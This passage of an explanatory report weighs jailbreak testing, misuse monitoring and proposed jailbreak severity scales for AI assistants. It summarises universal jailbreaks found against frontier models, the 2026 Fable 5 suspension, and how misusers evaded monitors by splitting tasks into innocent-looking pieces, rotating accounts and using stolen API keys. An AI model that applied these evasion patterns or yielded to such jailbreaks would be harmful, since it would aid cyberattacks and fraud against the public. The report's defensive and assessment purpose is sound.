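Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has had much more success as an attacker. In April 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version of them worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

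The institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing covered by OpenAI's July report, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as developing attacks on software, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. CNAS reports that the institute also jailbroke Fable 5, within hours for single questions and within days for longer tasks. Anthropic said at the end of June that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably considered the institute's jailbreak narrower.

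### Why the figures can't be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol has one of the best results in FAR.AI's test and a poor one in UK AISI's, most likely because the attackers had different methods and information. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks, so its result of "none found" overstates how safe Sol is against skilled attackers. UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI let them see its exact policies, the filters' verdicts in real time and the reasoning of the model that checks answers. A real attacker would have none of this information and would probably need longer than the experts, who succeeded within hours. OpenAI's fixes between the two tests may also explain part of the difference.

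Hours of testing aren't directly comparable either. Specialists who have broken similar systems before can achieve more in six hours than is achieved in 1,736 hours divided among many participants, some of whom will have tried the same ideas.

Some tests measure the share of attempts that succeed, while others measure whether any attempt succeeds. The single serious failure in Anthropic's test is a success rate of about 0.0005%, compared with Cisco's 8%, but this difference matters less if the jailbreak can be reused. An attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak doesn't need to repeat the earlier failures and can share it with others, so the effort needed to find the first success matters more than the average success rate.

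A jailbreak can also have a substantial success rate and still fail every attempt in a small test. In a 2025 NBC News test, one jailbreak failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, 20 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

Testers define success differently too. Timm and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to work on more than 75% of requests in one area. Anthropic's headline result concerns jailbreaks that get answers to all eight questions, but the same paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of them. The one serious failure in Anthropic's test involved a jailbreak that worked on at least six of the eight, which would seem to count as universal under that definition. MLCommons says organisations choose their own collections of attacks, often informally, which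 makes results hard to reproduce.

Finally, some tests cover only part of the product that customers use. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out the filters, which OpenAI says make it much harder for users to get harmful help. Testing the model alone can therefore make a product look easier to misuse than it is.

Testing only the main model can also make a product look safer than it is. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that the same jailbreak worked 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model still available in the product. ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, when they reached their message limit, so an attacker could get past GPT-5's refusals by sending enough messages. These models are now out of date, but developers still send some requests to weaker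 models. That is sensible if the weaker model can't give dangerous help, but testing the main model doesn't establish this.

### The figure to use in a rating

For harms where one success is enough, such as help with a serious cyberattack, a rating should be based on how much effort skilled attackers needed to find a reusable jailbreak for the complete product. The attackers should have been free to adapt, and the test should cover the harm in question. An average success rate is less useful here because it mixes experts with people who give up after one refusal.

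For GPT-5.6 Sol and cybersecurity, the best available figure for how long a jailbreak takes is UK AISI's, which is hours for experts with inside information. An assessor can reasonably expect attackers without that information to need longer, and can rate misuse as less likely because few people have the skills. But the assessor shouldn't assume that the safeguards will stop a determined and skilled group. For such a group, a low rating would have to be based on what the attackers could already do without the model, or on monitoring.

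Consistent with this, OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. OpenAI says a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make little progress. It therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Its automated search for them used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The institute's experts still found other universal jailbreaks, so even a very large automated search does not replace the need for skilled people.

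For misuse that does little damage each time but happens often, such as drafting scam messages, the shop needs a different figure, the share of realistic attempts that get through. This is the right figure because stopping 95% of attempts prevents roughly 95% of the harm, provided that the fraudsters don't keep trying.

The shop probably won't find either figure for its own assistant. Outside testers mostly choose flagship models, and a support chat is more likely to use a cheap one. Results for a flagship may not apply even to cheaper models in the same family. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, lacks the activation filters that protect Sol and Terra, although OpenAI also rates it High in biology and cybersecurity. If nobody has tested the model and filters that the shop uses, the shop should assume that a skilled attacker can get past them.

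The shop can measure the more common kind of misuse itself. A tester would try to get scam messages from the finished assistant, using the shop's own settings and every model the assistant might switch to. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed, the shop would need about 300 attempts without a success. It would have to repeat the test whenever it or the developer changed the model or the filters.

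## What monitoring adds to a rating

The shop's fourth premise is that monitoring catches the misuse that refusals and filters let through in time to prevent harm. A monitor that finds every misuser a week late can prevent none of the harm. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how long the harm takes as well as how much misuse the monitor finds.

### Forms of monitoring

Checks during a conversation work fastest and can still prevent the rest of it. They resemble filters, but they follow the direction of the whole chat and can stop more than a single message. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence. If it ends several, OpenAI may pause the account.

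Log review happens hours or days after a conversation, so it can use slower software and look for things nobody knew about at the time, such as a jailbreak discovered since. It can stop the same person from getting more answers, though it can't take back the ones already given.

Account-level monitoring compares many conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message may look harmless by itself but still belong to a worrying pattern across several chats. In the shop's case, one customer might ask for a slightly different delivery notice every evening. Such monitoring can prevent the later stages of a long project.

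Human investigation usually starts with an alert from one of the automated systems. OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, pass it on for closer examination or ban the user. Investigators can also find a banned person's other accounts and warn victims. Investigators are the slowest part of the system, but they can shut down a whole operation when software might close only one account.

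### Long campaigns and single answers

Suppose a monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each conversation in a fraud campaign. A fraudster who needs 50 conversations has a 99.5% chance of setting off at least one alert. On average, nine conversations pass unnoticed before the first alert, so a shop that closes the account promptly prevents most of the campaign. Someone who needs a single answer has only a 10% chance of setting off an alert, and will have read the answer by the time anyone reviews the conversation.

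Attackers can lower their chance of being caught by making each conversation look innocent or by spreading the work across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, has examples of both. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which all look like office work. A man producing fake news for rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. In cases like these, the independence assumption overstates the chance of detection, because a monitor that misses one such request will probably miss the next.

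### Nine real alerts among a thousand false ones

In the invented example from earlier, the shop's assistant handles a million conversations a year, including 50 attempts at serious misuse. Suppose refusals and filters stop 40 of these and the other 10 succeed. The monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
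| Harmful, not blocked | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,950 | About 1,000 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is a real case of misuse, even though the monitor is correct about 99.9% of the time. If the shop closed every flagged account automatically, it would turn away about 110 honest customers for each misuser.

A person therefore has to read the alerts, which takes about 84 hours a year at five minutes each. A shop can manage that, but a service with a billion conversations and the same rates would need roughly 50 full-time reviewers.

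Reducing false positives helps more than catching the last harmful conversation. Catching all ten would add one real alert to the nine, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones. A company can also run a second automated check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, staff have 18 alerts to read, eight of them real. But the system would then miss about two of the ten harmful conversations instead of one. The 1% is probably optimistic, since two checks tend to make the same mistakes.

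The shop can also start with people whose requests its safeguards have already blocked. If the safeguards stopped 500 harmless conversations along with the 40 harmful ones, about 7% of the blocked conversations are harmful, compared with 0.001% of the rest. One case in Anthropic's report began this way in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that was giving dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service.

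Even a suspicious group contains mostly harmless work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### What monitoring has caught, and how late

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group presented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into pieces that each looked acceptable.

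The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company later improved its filters for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect them earlier. It doesn't say when the campaign started, so the delay before detection, which is the most important number for judging the monitoring, is unknown.

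An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model. Stolen keys weaken account-level monitoring because the traffic appears to come from the customer who owns the key. In one operation described in the 2026 report, a lone hacker used stolen keys for a month against 42 organisations, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. In another, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks.

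The ShinyHunters cases also show how little time a monitor may have. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that raised the alarm the next day could have protected only later victims.

Outsiders found some operations before Anthropic did. Anthropic discovered an account behind pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project. A tip from OpenAI led it to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several companies' models, so sharing such information makes sense.

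Developers have an advantage against influence campaigns because they can see operators writing the material before anyone publishes it. Anthropic removed an account that had supplied about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little visible interest. The company says it acted before the network could build a real audience. That may be true, but influence campaigns often fail to find an audience anyway, so low readership is weak evidence that the ban prevented harm.

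OpenAI's published cases also mostly involve fraud and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned a cluster of accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described expert community.

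Bans often don't last. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had to ban again a year after exposing it. The operator of the biology platform regained access to Claude within days. A ban also doesn't remove what the attacker has already built. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so closing his account didn't shut it down.

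An assessor cannot tell from any of these reports what share of misuse is caught by monitoring. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and describes them as untypical. A company with a long list of bans could be catching nearly all of its misusers, or only a few of a great many.

### Keeping logs

Investigators can review only data that has been retained. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that this lets the company study and counter jailbreaks. Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks eventually and relies on monitoring to shut them down quickly. It also acknowledges that the retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

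The customers have reason to object, since a law firm or a hospital may have promised its own clients that nobody else will store their information. Many developers therefore offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep requests and answers after replying. Filters can still work under this arrangement, but nobody can review the exchanges later. The biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

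Thirty days is a compromise between these interests. Suppose a three-week campaign ends and an investigation starts two weeks later. The logs would cover the last 16 days of the campaign but not the first five, unless the developer keeps flagged conversations longer.

Stored conversations create risks of their own, partly because governments can request them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other user data. Investigators may also read messages from people who have never dealt with the company. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's investigators then came across internal company documents and working passwords that their owners had almost certainly not meant to share with Anthropic.

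A shop can reduce these risks without giving up review. It can delete ordinary chats after a few weeks, keep flagged ones longer, remove card numbers before storing chats, and limit who can read them. OpenAI also restricts its reviewers' access and has them work in secure systems.

### When to tell the police

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It applies the criteria flexibly, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Constantin reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Without knowing how many of these referrals involved a real danger, nobody can tell whether the threshold is too high or too low. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

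The case for a low threshold for reporting is that one missed warning could lead to deaths. The case against it is that a company that forwarded every alert would mostly report people who discussed violence because they were writing a novel, following the news or frightened of someone. Some people in distress might also stop asking for help if they expected a visit from the police. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well a reviewer can recognise a real threat from text alone, and there is little public evidence about that.

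The shop needs a simpler rule, since it will rarely see anything of this kind. It should decide in advance which employee is alerted to a threat made in the chat window, including outside office hours, and who may call the police.

### What the shop and the developer can each see

The developer sees traffic from thousands of products. If a new jailbreak appears in 50 of them in one afternoon, the developer can recognise it, while each deployer sees only one odd conversation. The developer may also hear from other AI companies about a group they have just banned.

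The shop knows things that never reach the developer. It can connect a chat to a customer's orders and refunds, and it hears from people who have received a fake delivery notice. It can also tell its customers apart, which the developer often can't.

Without the deployer's context, a developer can miss a very large operation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. They talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The studio had the information the developer lacked, but it was also committing the fraud, so developers can't leave all monitoring to their customers.

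Sometimes the evidence comes from a third party. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters report that Russian-speaking criminals used the coding assistant Cursor to break into a Belgian chemical company and six other firms. The information came from the cybersecurity company Gambit Security.

When responsibility is divided this way, each side may assume that the other is monitoring. The shop might delete its chats every night for privacy, believing that the developer reviews them, while the developer keeps nothing because the shop bought zero retention. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that no one can review the chats later.

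A written agreement can prevent this by stating who watches for each kind of harm, how long each side keeps logs and whom to call about an alert. The shop can also assign each customer a random identifier and attach it to their requests. The developer could then see that one customer had sent 300 suspicious messages, but not who the customer was.

The shop should also monitor use of its own API key. Anthropic lists websites and chatbots among the places where customers accidentally expose keys. A thief with the shop's key can use the model without going through the chat window, which bypasses the shop's message cap and chat monitoring. The shop could notice the theft by comparing the developer's bill with the number of chats on its website.

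### Counting monitoring in the rating

Monitoring should lower the score for a particular harm only as far as it interrupts that harm. Suppose a fraudster needs to send 200 messages over 20 days. If the shop notices and closes the account at the end of the second day, it prevents about 90% of the messages, but it's too late to prevent any harm from a single dangerous answer that somebody read on the first day. An assessor who subtracts the same point for monitoring from both scores will underrate the risk from the single answer. The risk of being caught may deter some people, but probably not many in a chat that requires no account.

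More generally, monitoring replaces guesses about likelihood with counts, but the shop needs to know how much its monitor misses before it can interpret them. It can estimate this by having staff hold realistic test conversations without warning the reviewers. Suppose the monitor flags 12 of 20 tests, or 60%, and has found six real cases this year. The true number of cases is then probably around ten. With only 20 tests, though, the catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would mean about 7 to 17 real cases. The tests also show how long the shop takes to respond, especially if some are run at off-hours, such as Saturday night.

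Without such tests, a year with no alerts is weak evidence of low risk. If ratings relied on it, a company could even give itself a lower rating by looking less carefully and finding less misuse.

### When to rate the feature again

A rating describes a particular product at a particular time, so certain events should trigger a new one.

| Event | What it may change | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
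| A new underlying model | Abilities and refusals | What a jailbreak would release, and how hard it is to find |
| A new tool or source of data | What an attacker can do or steal | The severity of every harm that involves it |
| A new group of users, language or channel | The number and kind of attempts | Likelihood, and whether filters and monitoring cover the new traffic |
| An incident | Confidence in whichever safeguard failed | That safeguard, and how often similar cases went unnoticed |
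| A newly found jailbreak | The strength of refusals and filters | Whether it works on the finished assistant |

The shop can plan for a new tool and should finish the new rating before launching it. It has less control over the other events. Developers retire old models, for instance, so the shop will eventually have to change its assistant even if it doesn't want to. A published jailbreak is the most urgent event. If the shop can't test it quickly, it can switch off the assistant's riskiest tools until it has. A change in monitoring, such as a move to zero retention, also calls for a new rating if the old one gave credit for log review.

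Several published rules require reassessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies again when a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature, means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably fits. Developers who sign the EU's code for general-purpose models agree to update their safety reports when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, as new tools or a serious incident can. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Canada's directive requires federal departments to update their impact assessment when a system's functions or scope change.

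None of these four rules applies to a shop with a parcel assistant, so the shop has to write the triggers into its own procedures and name the person who acts on them. It should also set a fixed review date, because it may never hear about a new jailbreak or an unannounced change to the model.

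## Scoring the severity of a single jailbreak

When someone finds a new jailbreak, the shop has to decide whether its rating still stands. The rating doesn't help much, because it describes the assistant with its safeguards working. The shop needs to know what the jailbreak gives an attacker and how many people could use it.

This decision will come up often. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long it takes to find a successful prompt, which could be minutes or months. If every jailbreak overturned the rating, no product built on a language model could keep a low rating for long.

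### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for settling it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
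| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon bypassed them and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After US officials learned of the researchers' report, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, effective immediately, that covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

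The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the government's concern, but the public facts support a strong case for acting. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A way past Fable 5's safeguards might have given that ability to anyone with an account. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. According to CNAS, the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

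Officials also had reason to think attackers could get further, because UK AISI had already jailbroken Fable 5 for longer tasks (CNAS cites the model's system card for this result). Amazon's researchers might not have reached the limit of their own technique. A successful attack on a power grid could not be undone, unlike a suspension, which the government could lift after two weeks.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models and found that several, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also cited thousands of hours of testing before launch, involving the US government, UK AISI and private organisations. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so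 recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. When it wrote its statement, it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic has the better argument about what the researchers obtained. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the jailbreak as minor at most, though Techzine says it knows very little about the specifics. But a model that finds easy flaws after a jailbreak might also find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons in its announcement cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't establish how much further the technique could have gone.

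Anthropic's first statement also made the finding sound less serious than its later statement did. On 12 June Anthropic described a few minor flaws that were already known, and it didn't mention the demonstration code until 30 June. Its categories treat developing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's filter should block. The demonstration code may not belong in that category, because Haiku 4.5 can also write it, but it is more serious than a list of flaws.

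According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed with the company that both were extraordinarily strong. The episode still left users with a filter that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### What CVSS does for software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposed solution on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. CVSS gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. The numbers correspond to labels from None to Critical, so a software company and its customers can mean the same thing by "high".

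CVSS is less useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber explains that the base score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

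Those additions took the software industry about two decades. A jailbreak score will have the same gaps if it describes only the technique.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined four criteria when it announced Fable 5's return. Within days it published a fuller draft, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are only informational to CJS-1 through CJS-4 for low, medium, high and critical severity. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

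The level depends on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools do the same, or an expert has to separate good output from bad |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the technique succeeds within a try or two | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
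| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak might take an expert prompter many attempts but produce work that a professional hacker would value. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

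The scorer adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding makes some sense on a scale whose levels rise by multiples, whereas multiplying ranks was one of the faults of the risk matrices discussed earlier. If one extra point on any axis meant five times as much expected harm, a jailbreak with an extra point for breadth and another for discoverability would have 25 times the expected harm, and adding two points would represent that correctly. Logarithms work the same way, and Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit". However, nobody has shown that a point on one axis represents the same multiple as a point on another, so the sum is a rough guide.

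Simply adding the scores would also overrate popular but useless jailbreaks. A public trick that got a model to repeat textbook facts about hacking could score highly for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Anthropic avoids this by scoring capability gain first. If the gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0.

Under that rule, changing the capability gain score from 0 to 1 can raise the severity level sharply. Suppose two assessors agree that a jailbreak is broad, easy to use and public, but one thinks it adds nothing to existing tools and the other thinks it adds a little. The first assigns CJS-0, while the second adds up all four scores and could arrive at a much higher level.

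Anthropic lets the scorer raise the initial level but not lower it. The scorer may raise it because developers can't fix the jailbreak soon, because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other open findings, or because an output is severe by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. This rule prevents a company from lowering the level when the total is awkward, but the company can still choose low scores on the axes in the first place.

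### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021.

The model's output is essentially the same in both versions. In the version set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, and the jailbreak is severe because it shows an attacker a flaw that defenders don't know about. In the version set today, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

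The 2021 version also shows why the scorer needs permission to raise a level. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth. If the technique's discoverer told only the developer, it could also score 0 for discoverability. The total might then be low even though the jailbreak had exposed computers around the world, so the scorer would have to raise the level based on the output alone.

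A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the comparison tools. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding is like the present-day Log4Shell case and would be CJS-0. The objection to moving baselines applies here too, since each new release can make the next jailbreak look less important.

Researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak on known flaws because the model's answers are easy to check. A jailbreak tested this way can easily score zero by accident. A fairer test would also use flaws that became public after the model was trained and that weaker models can't find. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra on recent flaws in Chrome's V8 software.

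### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

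| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Similar cyberattack abilities to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesigning the jailbreak |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
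| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy this as a service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model improves on what is for sale. The Forum still expects the developer to handle such cases under its usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

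Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. If the maximum applies at every level, it would reduce the sudden jump in ratings in Anthropic's draft, because a jailbreak that added only a little capability could not get a high rating just for being easy to use and widely known.

The lowest capability gain score, 0, is defined by comparison with existing tools, while the highest, 3, is defined by comparison with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a weak model could fit both definitions, since it might release everything the model can do and still add nothing to what attackers already have. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests that such a jailbreak should score 0, but assessors could easily disagree.

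Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it. The framework's similarity to Anthropic's draft is unsurprising, because Anthropic was already working on a common scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Forum members. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

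### CNAS's four axes

CNAS designed its proposal to help the US government decide how to respond. It would judge a jailbreak on these points:

- universality, from a single prompt to many prompts in several areas
- depth, from one exchange to a long conversation or an extended task by an agent
- unlocks, from harmless or already available content to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach
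- diffusion, from one sophisticated team to a prompt that anybody can copy

The main addition is depth, because a jailbreak that works for one question may fail halfway through a long operation. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore became more worrying when its experts extended it from single exchanges to multi-step tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although a scorer could count it under capability gain or breadth.

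CNAS doesn't assign points or give a rule for combining the axes, but it says the response should grow with the risk. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch, while a worse one might lead the government to require identity checks or cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which may be quicker than fixing the model.

### 0DIN's weighted formula

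0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models. R is retargetability, the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. F is fidelity, the average quality of the answers. All four run from 0 to 1.

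In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models. It works on two of three subjects, and its answers average 80% for quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

With the same five vendors and ten models, a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject but affected only one model from one vendor would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. It would rank slightly below 0DIN's example even if that model were by far the most dangerous of the ten. Counting affected models makes more sense for a bounty programme that has to warn several companies than for deciding whether one product is safe.

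The formula also has no term for what attackers could get elsewhere. 0DIN partly compensates by requiring a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too willing to bypass content policies. That removes some trivial findings, but a detailed answer can still score well even if the same details are available in a library.

| Scale | Misuse it covers | Comparison with existing tools | What it has in common with CVSS |
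|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Cyber | Yes, and a zero ends the scoring | Labels from None to Critical |
| Frontier Model Forum | Cyber | Yes, and it limits the whole rating | Separate measures of damage and ease of attack |
| CNAS | Any | Yes, as part of "unlocks" | The idea of a common assessment, without a number |
| 0DIN | Drugs, chemical and biological weapons, copyright | No | A score from 0 to 10 |

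The proposals' scores aren't interchangeable with each other or with CVSS scores. For example, a 6.95 from 0DIN doesn't show where a jailbreak would fall on the CJS scale. None of the four proposals has a separate score for whether criminals are already using the jailbreak, a gap that EPSS fills for software. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Anthropic does consider active use when deciding how quickly to respond to the most severe cases.

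### Who should assign the score

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by AI developers will have a credibility problem, because they will use it to judge their own products. Techzine similarly describes Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. In the Fable 5 case, a score of zero would have supported Anthropic's argument for putting its most capable public model back on sale.

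A developer has good reasons to score first. It can run the jailbreak against a version of the model without safeguards, search its logs for earlier uses and compare the finding with others it has received. An outsider may need weeks to arrange the same access. Other scorers have interests in the result too. A researcher may want a high score to earn a bounty or build a reputation. An official may also lean towards a high score, because they will get more blame for leaving a dangerous model online than for suspending a harmless one.

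Making scores checkable seems more practical than looking for a scorer with no interest in the result. The developer would publish the score on each axis, name the models it used for comparison, and give a trusted outside body the technique and the test tasks. Anthropic did part of this when it named the models that reproduced Amazon's results. A second scorer is most useful for capability gain, because a zero on that axis sets the severity level by itself.

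CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving reports, reproducing each attack and testing it on other companies' models. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Government scorers would have more authority than a company, though they might have found it hard to contradict the Commerce Department in June.

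Resilient Cyber would rather give the work to an independent security body such as OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers AI security more broadly and had reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among its founders, so developers would still take part without owning the scale.

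### When low scores add up

Scoring jailbreaks one at a time can hide the danger of having many. If each CJS level were five times as serious as the one below, five CJS-1 findings would be about as serious as one CJS-2, and 25 would match one CJS-3. A developer with many unfixed minor jailbreaks could therefore have a major problem even though no single report looked urgent.

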